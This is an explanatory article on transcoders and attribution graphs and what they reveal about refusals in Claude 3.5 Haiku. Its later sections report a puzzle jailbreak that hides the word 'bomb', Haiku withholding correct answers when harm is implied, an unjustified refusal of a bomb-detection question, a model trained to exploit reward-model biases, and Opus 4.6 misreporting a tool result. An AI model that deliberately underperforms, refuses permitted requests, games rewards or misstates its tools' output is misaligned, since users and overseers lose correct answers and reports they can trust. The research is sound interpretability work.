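Suppose one neuron in an MLP adds the activations of a killing feature and a people feature, subtracts 5, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output then activates a harmful-request feature. When a user asks how to kill a neighbour, both features have an activation of 4, so the neuron outputs 3, and any rise in the killing feature raises the output by the same amount. When a user asks how to kill a Python process, the killing feature is still at 4 but the people feature is at 0, so the neuron outputs 0, and a small rise in the killing feature changes nothing. The link from the killing feature to the harmful-request feature therefore has a strength of 1 on the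 first prompt and 0 on the second. A real MLP has thousands of neurons that behave like this, and a typical SAE feature depends on many of them.

The same problem shows up in the gradient. Let *z* be the activation of a feature before the MLP, *z′* that of a feature after it, and *y* the MLP's output. The estimated contribution is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

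and the last factor changes from prompt to prompt. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrated what this costs. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The result doesn't reveal whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general figure, but that figure no longer shows what mattered on any particular prompt.

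### Bridging the MLP

Their solution was to replace the MLP with a *transcoder*, an idea that others had suggested but not developed. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE rebuilds its own input. For an input *x*, it computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

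and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly the transcoder imitates the MLP, and the second is the same kind of sparsity penalty as in an SAE. Each feature *i* has an encoder vector *eᵢ*, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector *dᵢ*, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

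At a single token, feature *i* then contributes to the input of a feature *j* in a later layer by

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation *zᵢ* depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. In the example above, a transcoder could learn a feature for killing people that adds the killing and people activations and has a bias of −5. The killing feature contributes 4 × 1 = 4 to the new feature on both prompts. On the neighbour prompt, the people feature contributes another 4, so the total of 8 outweighs the bias and the new feature becomes active. On the Python prompt, the total is too small to outweigh the bias, so the new feature stays off. The nonlinearity remains, but it is now inside a feature that a person can interpret, and the links between features are the same on every prompt.

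This also lets researchers learn about a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one GPT-2 Small feature by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish surnames.

Transcoder features were about as interpretable as SAE features in a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model. The researchers found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did about as well as SAEs or better at combining accuracy with few active features.

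### Features that write to many layers

Dunefsky and colleagues trained each transcoder on one layer, a design now called a *per-layer transcoder*. Models often carry the same concept through many layers, so per-layer transcoders tend to learn many near-copies of one feature, all of which appear in the graph. To avoid this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing*. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

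Let *x^ℓ* be the residual stream at layer *ℓ*, *y^ℓ* the real MLP output there, and *a^ℓ* the activations of the features that read at that layer. Then

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds the feature's learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The sum shows what makes the design cross-layer: the predicted MLP output at layer *ℓ* draws on features from every layer up to *ℓ*, through a separate decoder for each pair of layers. Training minimises

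$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where λ and *c* are constants chosen in advance and ‖*W*‖ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features. Including the decoder length stops the training process from evading the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoders to compensate.

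Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model averaged 88 active features per token, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku averaged 235, with an error of about 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLPs with a CLT produces a *replacement model*. Small errors in its early layers grow as later layers process them. For the research model, the replacement's top next token matched the original's about half the time. The test was fairly hard, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model whose top token differs from the original's half the time can't explain a specific refusal.

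### The local replacement model

To explain one particular output, researchers build a version of the replacement model that reproduces it exactly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out the procedure, which comes from Ameisen and colleagues:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activity.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder features that write to its output.
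3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.
4. Hold the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps at the values they had in the original run.

The error terms make up for everything the transcoder missed, so this *local replacement model* has the same activations and output as the original. This holds only for this prompt, because the errors and frozen values come from it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is reliable only near one point. Because the error terms force the outputs to match, the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Researchers have to test that separately by intervening on both.

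Freezing makes the effects of features on one another linear. The residual stream at any point is a sum of the token's embedding, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Each MLP output is now a weighted sum of feature activations plus a constant error. With its attention weights fixed, an attention head multiplies the vectors at earlier tokens by fixed matrices and adds the results. Normalisation divides by a fixed number. So the input to any feature is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, the embeddings and the errors, and the only nonlinear step left is the feature's own threshold.

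As with RelP, freezing the attention weights leaves out why a head attended to a particular token, which is sometimes the important part.

### Edge weights

An attribution graph has a node for each token embedding, each active feature at each token, each error term and each output logit. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *aₛ* is the activation of the source and *w* is the strength of the connection. For two features, the connection strength is

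$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

Here *dₛ^ℓ* is the vector that the source adds to the MLP output at layer *ℓ*, and *eₜ* is the target's encoder vector. The matrix *J* describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source's output to the target's input, summed over every route through attention heads and the residual stream that doesn't pass through another MLP. If no route uses an attention head, *J* changes the vector only through normalisation, and the formula reduces to the dot product from the single-layer transcoder.

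An edge weight is a gradient-times-activation score whose target metric is the input of another feature. In the original model such a score is only an estimate, because the metric may curve. In the local replacement model there is no curvature between one feature and the next, so the score is exact, and the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

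In the killing-people feature example, the two incoming edges of 4 each sum to 8. If the transcoder has bias terms, they add a constant. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace ends when it reaches one.

One backward pass gives all the edges into a target node. The software starts from the target's encoder vector, passes it back through the frozen model as a gradient, and at each earlier node takes the gradient's dot product with that node's contribution. It repeats this for each target. Hanna and Ameisen limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, and building one took from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for a model with 14 billion.

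They included the most probable next tokens as outputs, stopping when these covered 95% of the probability or numbered ten. They also subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary from each output's logit, which removes effects that raise every token's logit equally. Features that favour "I" and "Here" equally can still appear in the graph, unless the target is the difference between those two logits.

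### What a graph adds to a ranking

Attribution scores identify individual features, and a graph also shows the paths that connect them to the output. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the earlier Anthropic note used attribution scores to find a basketball feature at the token "Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues drew the graph for the same prompt in their 18-layer model, which gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, and found two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of many sports. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and leads to basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

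If the paths are parallel, suppressing the features at the start of one should affect the answer but leave the other path mostly unchanged. The researchers tried this and got that result. A ranking could have put all these features near the top without showing which of them depended on which.

### Influence scores

A single edge shows only a direct effect. To measure how much a feature contributes by every route, Ameisen and colleagues compute an *influence score*. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide the edges into each node by their total so that they sum to 1. Let *A* be the resulting table, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, *A*³ gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total is

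$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only ever lead forward through the model, so no path can be longer than the number of layers allows. A node's influence score is its entry in the output logit's row of *B*. If the graph has several output logits, the score is an average weighted by their probabilities.

In an invented example, the output is the logit of "I". It receives 0.6 of its input from a harmful-request feature (F2), 0.1 from a killing feature (F1), and 0.3 from error nodes. F2 receives 0.7 of its input from F1 and 0.3 from error nodes, and F1 receives all of its input from the token "kill".

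| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 (harmful request) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| F1 (killing) | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Token "kill" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Error nodes | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0 | 0.48 |

F1 has a direct share of only 0.1 but an influence of 0.52, because it affects the logit mostly through F2. Someone who looked only at the edges into the logit would probably dismiss F1.

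Since the calculation starts by discarding signs, it doesn't distinguish features that promote refusal from those that oppose it. Suppose F2 were a technical-help feature that lowers the logit of "I" by the same amount. F1 would then lower the logit on balance, since its effect through F2 outweighs its small direct effect, but every number in the table would stay the same. To recover the direction, a researcher has to multiply the signs of the original edges along each path. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, but then features that oppose the output lose their influence. The glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), however, describes influence as signed.

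A feature with a small influence score can still be important. Hanna and Ameisen studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The features for the planned word had only a modest share of the influence, yet removing them made the model less likely to say "an". The researchers think that much of the remaining influence ran through features that called for an article and promoted both "a" and "an". The same could easily happen with a refusal, where features that help start any kind of reply could have much more influence than the ones that make the reply a refusal.

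### How much of the output a graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation runs through features rather than errors. The *replacement score* is the tokens' share of the combined influence of tokens and error nodes. In the small graph it is 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.48) = 0.52, so just over half of the influence on the logit can be traced back to the prompt. The *completeness score* takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes and averages these shares, giving more weight to influential nodes. The share is 0.7 for the logit and F2, and 1 for F1. With weights of 1 for the logit, 0.6 for F2 and 0.52 for F1, the average is 0.77.

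Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit to paths that features only partly explain. An error early in a long path removes the whole path from the replacement score but lowers completeness only at the node where the error enters. The replacement score is more relevant for tracing a refusal back to the words that triggered it. But a high value on either measure means only that the error nodes are small. The features could still be hard to interpret, or the original model could work differently.

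*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes different versions of both scores on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. When a user selects and groups some features from a graph, only the features in those groups count toward the scores. A score for a hand-picked subgraph is therefore not comparable with the score of the same name for the full graph.

### Pruning and grouping

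Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. *Pruning* reduces it to a size a person can read. The standard method sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by its target's influence, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98% of the total. In the small graph, the edge from F1 to F2 scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the edge from F1 to the logit scores 0.1, so pruning would remove the direct edge first.

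Pruning with these settings typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds are arbitrary, and they affect how much of the computation the graph shows. If we count pruned nodes as errors, their graph for a made-up acronym had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default) and 0.58 with 27.

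A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features that play similar roles into *supernodes*. In a graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for every case. A published diagram with six boxes therefore partly reflects human judgement, and it usually leaves out features that the researchers considered necessary but uninteresting, such as one that activates when the prompt is a maths problem.

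### Cross-layer or per-layer

The choice of transcoder greatly affects the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from prompt to output for an analogy about capital cities was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, both with 10 million features. (In the small graph, the average is (0.1 × 2 + 0.42 × 3) / 0.52, or about 2.8.) For a sentence about contacting a patent examiner by telephone, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the per-layer graph, while completeness was nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The replacement scores may differ more than completeness does because shorter paths have fewer points where an error can enter. These are single examples, but the CLT also did better on average across a set of ordinary texts.

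Much of the difference comes from features that repeat the same concept across layers. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows with each layer, and normalisation then shrinks a concept's contribution unless later layers keep amplifying it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them with a few features at the start that write to all the later layers. The shorter path is easier to read and less fragile, because a single missing feature can break a long chain.

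But a cross-layer feature can hide steps that the model takes. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works that way, the CLT reproduces its output through a different mechanism. A feature for a specific harm and a feature for refusal could reinforce each other in the same way, and a CLT graph might show only a single arrow between them.

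In a later joint report on replications by several organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers found that CLTs generally outperformed per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, but only moderately. *Skip transcoders*, which add a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output, reconstructed the MLP more accurately but mostly didn't achieve better replacement scores. The researchers also found that a replacement model can imitate a model's output better without explaining it better. When they fine-tuned transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to those of the original GPT-2, the predictions did get closer, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

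### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph describes one run. As Lindsey and colleagues put it, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not, directly, how it adds any two numbers. For more general claims, such as which concepts tend to activate a refusal feature, researchers can look at *global weights*, which don't depend on the prompt. For two CLT features, the global weight is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of everything the source writes before that layer:

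$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

This is the part of an edge's connection strength that passes directly through the residual stream, excluding normalisation and anything attention heads carry.

The difficulty is interference from superposition, which gives nearly every pair of features a nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues compared weights with activations on about 150 million tokens and found that, even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active at the same time. Such weights probably have no effect on what the model does.

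They therefore adjust each weight by how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{adjusted}} = V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

where 𝔼 is an average over many tokens. Pairs that are never active together now get zero, and many more of the top connections make sense to a human reader. But the adjustment also erases the strongest inhibitory connections. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and their adjusted weight is zero, although the connection matters a great deal. That is a serious gap for studying refusal. A model that answers an alarming but innocent question may do so because some feature kept a refusal feature off, and the adjusted weights would not reveal it.

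### Open tools and dictionaries

Anyone with a modest computer can now make attribution graphs for small models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds the graphs, displays them and runs interventions on the features, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. The library accepts logit differences as targets. They asked Google's Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas on the path to "Austin". When they suppressed these features and boosted features for California, the most likely answer changed from Austin (44%) to Sacramento (30%). Neuronpedia offers the same method through a web page that requires no programming. Its users had generated over 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint replication report.

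The models researchers can trace depend mostly on which ones have transcoders. Hanna and colleagues list per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, along with CLTs for the Gemma model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The largest collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some were fine-tuned on the chat models' own replies, which makes them better suited to studying refusals than dictionaries trained only on raw text. The collection has CLTs only for its two smallest models, because the number of parameters in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. According to Google DeepMind's interactive demo on Neuronpedia,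 *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the site is adding circuit tracing for the new dictionaries.

Researchers can train a CLT for another model, but this takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on a high-end H100 processor for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, a library for training and analysing CLTs, and used it to train one on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours with eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama. These scores are higher than those in the patent-examiner example, but the models and prompts differ, so the scores don't show that these CLTs are better.

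*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process images as well as text. Long conversations are harder to trace because the number of nodes grows with every token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the model's activity over each turn and trains an SAE on the averages, so the graph has nodes for each turn instead of each token. This could help trace a refusal to something the user wrote many messages earlier, though averaging discards which word mattered.

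So far, these tools have developed faster than researchers have applied them to refusals. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues noted that existing circuit work on refusals and jailbreaks consisted of case studies, and that no one had yet studied either systematically.

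## What traced graphs show about refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces refusals and many other behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that the company released in October 2024. Its CLT had 30 million features. The model is old by now and newer ones may refuse differently, but the paper is still probably the fullest account of a refusal as a series of steps.

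### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. The request doesn't include this fact, so the model has to supply it.

Fine-tuning taught Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the first token, "I". In the graph, the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the prompt lead to a group of features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. These activate features for harmful requests, which activate features for an assistant refusing. The refusal features then activate features that raise the logit of "I" at the start of a refusal. The researchers say the boundaries between the last three groups are fuzzy. Features that respond to the format of a chat between a human and an assistant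 also contribute.

The graph also includes features for warning the user, but the chat-format and refusal features inhibit them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that heavy training towards the standard apology causes this, since a warning would have been a good reply.

To test this account, they inhibited three groups of features in the original model, one group at a time, and recorded the model's most likely reply. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a different result for each group:

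- With the danger features inhibited, the refusal and warning features both weakened, and Haiku wrote the advertisement. It still added a warning eventually, because the intervention didn't cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own reply.
- With the harmful-request features inhibited, Haiku didn't refuse straight away, but its reply was closer to a public safety announcement than to an advertisement.
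- With the chat-format features inhibited, Haiku opened with a warning in capital letters not to mix the two.

The content of these replies is better evidence than the loss of the refusal. Almost any strong enough disturbance might stop a model from refusing, but it probably wouldn't produce a safety announcement in one case and an immediate warning in another. The warning is the most persuasive result because it follows from the graph's inhibitory edges, which show that the suppressed features had been inhibiting the warning features. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

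Still, this evidence comes from one prompt, with one reply per intervention. The interventions also pushed activations below zero, which no real prompt can do. The method holds features in earlier layers at the values the intervention implies, so some of the agreement between the graph and the measured changes in other features is guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, where agreement is not guaranteed.

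### A topic is not enough

A plain request for bomb-making instructions produced a similar graph. Features for "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb. These lead to features for dangerous weapon requests, then to general harmful-request and refusal features, and finally to "I".

To test whether the combination of topic and request matters, we need a case where the model represents the topic without the request. Lindsey and colleagues found one in a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get a model to comply with something it would normally refuse. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote the word and began to comply, then stopped and refused. In the graph for the solved word, separate groups of features contributed its letters, and none represented the whole word. After Haiku wrote the word, features for bombs became active, but the features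 for making bombs did not.

The researchers then activated a making-a-bomb feature at that point. Harmful-request features became active, and the probability of opening with "I" rose to 85%. When they instead activated features for bombs in general, the probability of a refusal never exceeded 6%, however strong the intervention. The general features serve as a control because they also concern bombs. The making-a-bomb intervention raised the feature well above its natural level, so it doesn't show that an ordinary activation would be enough to cause a refusal.

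The graphs were less successful at explaining when Haiku stopped complying. It stopped at the start of a new sentence, and in the graph, features for new sentences helped produce the word "However". When the researchers suppressed those features with the attention weights frozen, Haiku still refused but opened with "I", whereas it continued to comply when attention could change. The main mechanism therefore seems to work through attention patterns, which the graph holds constant.

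### Two hundred harmful prompts

For a broader check, Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a dataset of requests that a model should refuse. They averaged each feature's influence score over the graphs and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. These features were also strongly connected to one another in the global weights.

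The features' decoder vectors fell into several groups by meaning, though the researchers describe the clustering as weak. If refusal worked like a single yes-or-no classifier, the vectors should all point in much the same direction. The researchers consider the grouping consistent with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that a cone of many directions can control refusal.

This makes it less likely that the bleach graph was a fluke. For now, the several dozen features are good candidates for causing the refusals. But influence scores are unsigned, so some of these features may have opposed the refusals, and others may help start any reply from an assistant. Intervening on the features would help sort them, as would a matching set of harmless prompts.

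### Where the harmful-request features came from

Lindsey and colleagues also used the adjusted global weights to look for features that tend to activate a general harmful-request feature. These upstream features included ones for assassination, criminals and blackmail. Such features mostly respond to ordinary text like that used in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text from the internet and other sources. The harmful-request features respond to many kinds of harm, but typically only in chats where the human asks for something inappropriate.

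The researchers propose that the model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these categories to general harmful-request features, which trigger refusals. In the bleach example, the model would learn about chloramine in pretraining and learn to link that knowledge to an apology in fine-tuning.

This explanation is plausible, and it predicts the connections found. But those connections were traced in the finished model, and they might look the same if pretraining had already produced a weak general feature for harmful requests and fine-tuning only strengthened it. That alternative deserves some weight, since models without this fine-tuning already refuse to a substantial degree.

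The other evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a dictionary learns the features that are active in its training text. If refusals are rare in that text, the dictionary may miss refusal features that the model has.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that this kind of connection can form. Researchers had trained a model on fictional documents describing the known biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training), then trained it to exploit those biases. Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT for this model on pretraining data alone and found a feature for the biases. The feature was active on all 100 short questions and statements in chat format, but on only one of them without that format. Fine-tuning had most likely linked a concept from the documents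 to the role of assistant. Haiku may have acquired its harmful-request features in a similar way, but showing that would require tracing the same prompts before and after fine-tuning.

### Withholding the right answer

In a short note published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers tested Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1%. The base model, which had not been fine-tuned, scored 100% even with these statements.

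So fine-tuning made the difference, as expected under the proposed account. The note leaves open whether fine-tuning created the mechanism or extended one the base model already had.

An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing would give, so Haiku was not reliably choosing the wrong answer. Consistent with this, features for "correct answer" were still more active on the right option in about 93% of the questions, but some attention heads that normally pick out the right option no longer did so reliably. In these heads, features that detect harm interacted with a feature for "refuse and redirect", which is active when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This interaction lowered attention to the right option often enough that Haiku chose the wrong one about half the time.

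Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature brought accuracy back to 93%, which is strong evidence that the behaviour depended on it. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not consistently help. One explanation the researchers consider is that many features across many layers help detect harm, so removing one leaves the others in place.

The researchers could not have found this behaviour by tracing a graph back from "I", because the reply contains no apology. The mechanism also works through attention, so they had to examine how pairs of features change the attention weights.

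### Refusals from ignorance

Haiku also declines to answer when it lacks the information. Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name they expected to be unfamiliar to the model. Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. When they gave it an unfinished sentence about Batkin without the chat format, it completed the sentence with a made-up answer, pickleball. Training a model to continue text encourages this kind of guess, because a sport is what usually comes next in such a sentence. Fine-tuning discourages such guesses in the assistant role.

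The graph for the apology centres on a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information. The chat-format features activate this group directly, so it seems to be on by default for any question. The "can't answer" features are activated further by a group of "unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

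For the same question about Michael Jordan, the can't-answer features were weak or inactive. Features for Jordan inhibited them, both directly and through "known answer" features, which respond to questions about people and things the model is likely to know. Haiku therefore seems to decline by default, unless features for a familiar subject inhibit the refusal.

The researchers tested this by changing each group of features on both questions. In the table, "I" is the start of a refusal.

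| Question | Features changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer, raised | "Chess" 51%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | Unknown name, suppressed | "Chess" 88% |
| Batkin | Can't answer, suppressed | "Chess" 39% |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't answer, raised | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
| Jordan | Known answer, suppressed | Sometimes words such as "Underspecified" |
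| Jordan | Unknown name, raised | "Basketball" 99% |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit, but the last one doesn't. If unknown-name features promote a refusal, raising them should have made Haiku less likely to answer, but it kept answering "Basketball" until the intervention was strong enough to break the model. This may be because the known-answer features stayed at full strength and kept the can't-answer features weak. In that case, an unfamiliar name would cause a refusal only when no known-answer features counteract it. The researchers don't settle whether this is the reason.

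They also report that the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, and they conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism. I-don't-know replies may have other causes. In one case, traced in a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Haiku plays a child, which boosts "I don't know" features for a question it would normally answer correctly.

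The circuit helps explain some invented answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-answer features were active, though less so than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the can't-answer features and eventually produced a refusal. When asked about Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors, Haiku responded that it couldn't name a paper. When the researchers raised the known-answer features, it instead described him as an American author and credited him with a book called *The Batson Principle*. A plausible reading is that these features track whether a name is familiar, rather than whether Haiku can answer the question correctly.

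### What a graph can establish

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the examples as existence proofs, meaning that each mechanism operates in at least one context and may or may not operate in others. They don't say whether refusals are easier or harder to trace than other behaviours. If refusals are typical, the graph for a randomly chosen one would probably explain little.

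A good graph can suggest a cause specific enough to test, sometimes one that nobody had thought of. In an example Anthropic described in April 2025, researchers asked Haiku how to make a bomb, with spaces between the letters of "bomb", and Haiku refused. Features for "bomb" led straight to the harmful-request features, and the word "make" contributed very little. The researchers had expected the usual chain through features for making a bomb.

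If that was right, changing the verb should not change the outcome. The researchers replaced "make" with "detect", and Haiku still refused. It said that it did not provide advice about creating explosives, although the prompt now asked about detecting them. When the word was spelled normally, Haiku answered a question about detecting bombs. Ordinary tests of the model's replies then confirmed that the spelled-out word made refusals more likely. The researchers had not suspected this unjustified refusal until the graph led them to it.

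Tracing back from the harmful-request features mostly led to error nodes, so the graph did not explain why Haiku refused. The spelling may resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but the researchers found no direct evidence for this.

The same note shows how a label can mislead. Judging by their published example texts, some features seemed to be specifically about making bombs. When the researchers wrote more varied prompts, one of these features also responded to usernames containing "bomb" and to the bomb emoji. Labelling that feature "making a bomb" in a graph would give a neat but wrong explanation of why the model refused.

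It is much harder to draw conclusions from what a graph doesn't contain. A missing mechanism may be in the error nodes or in attention, or may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues see a very significant chance that a safety audit using their methods would miss the computation that matters. They say that an audit that found no problem should lower anyone's estimate of the danger only slightly.

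### Safety behaviour in newer models

Anthropic has continued to trace safety-related behaviour, mostly in short investigations. Judging by titles, RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated list of the company's interpretability publications, includes no other full-length study of refusals up to July 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes the work most similar to the Haiku work. The model sometimes misreported the results of its software tools. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found features for deception, so the investigators considered whether the model meant to deceive.

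The attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and attention to that earlier result outweighed attention to the tool's output. The deception features were active on tokens after the model had written the wrong report, which is too late to have caused it. The investigators think the model represented its answer as misleading once it had given it. Treating those features as causes would have led to a much more alarming conclusion. However, the graph can't rule out an intention to deceive that its features didn't capture.

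*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for the later model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that investigators also used gradient attributions to identify which SAE features were causally important. The features they studied included ones for guilt over wrongdoing, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

Two features can look alike but have different effects, which is a problem for every graph with human labels. Anthropic returned to this problem in May 2026. When the model was asked what colour grass is, two features both appeared to mean "green", but only one of them changed the answer when suppressed. The other mostly connected to features for writing colours as computer codes, and it mattered when the researchers asked for the code for green.

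In a test of whether a feature's downstream connections help predict if it matters, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 when it saw the texts that activate each feature and the tokens each one promotes. Adding each feature's main downstream connections improved the score to 0.355. The gain is modest and the test was very small, but the results suggest that even a careful reader of feature labels does only a little better than chance on hard cases.

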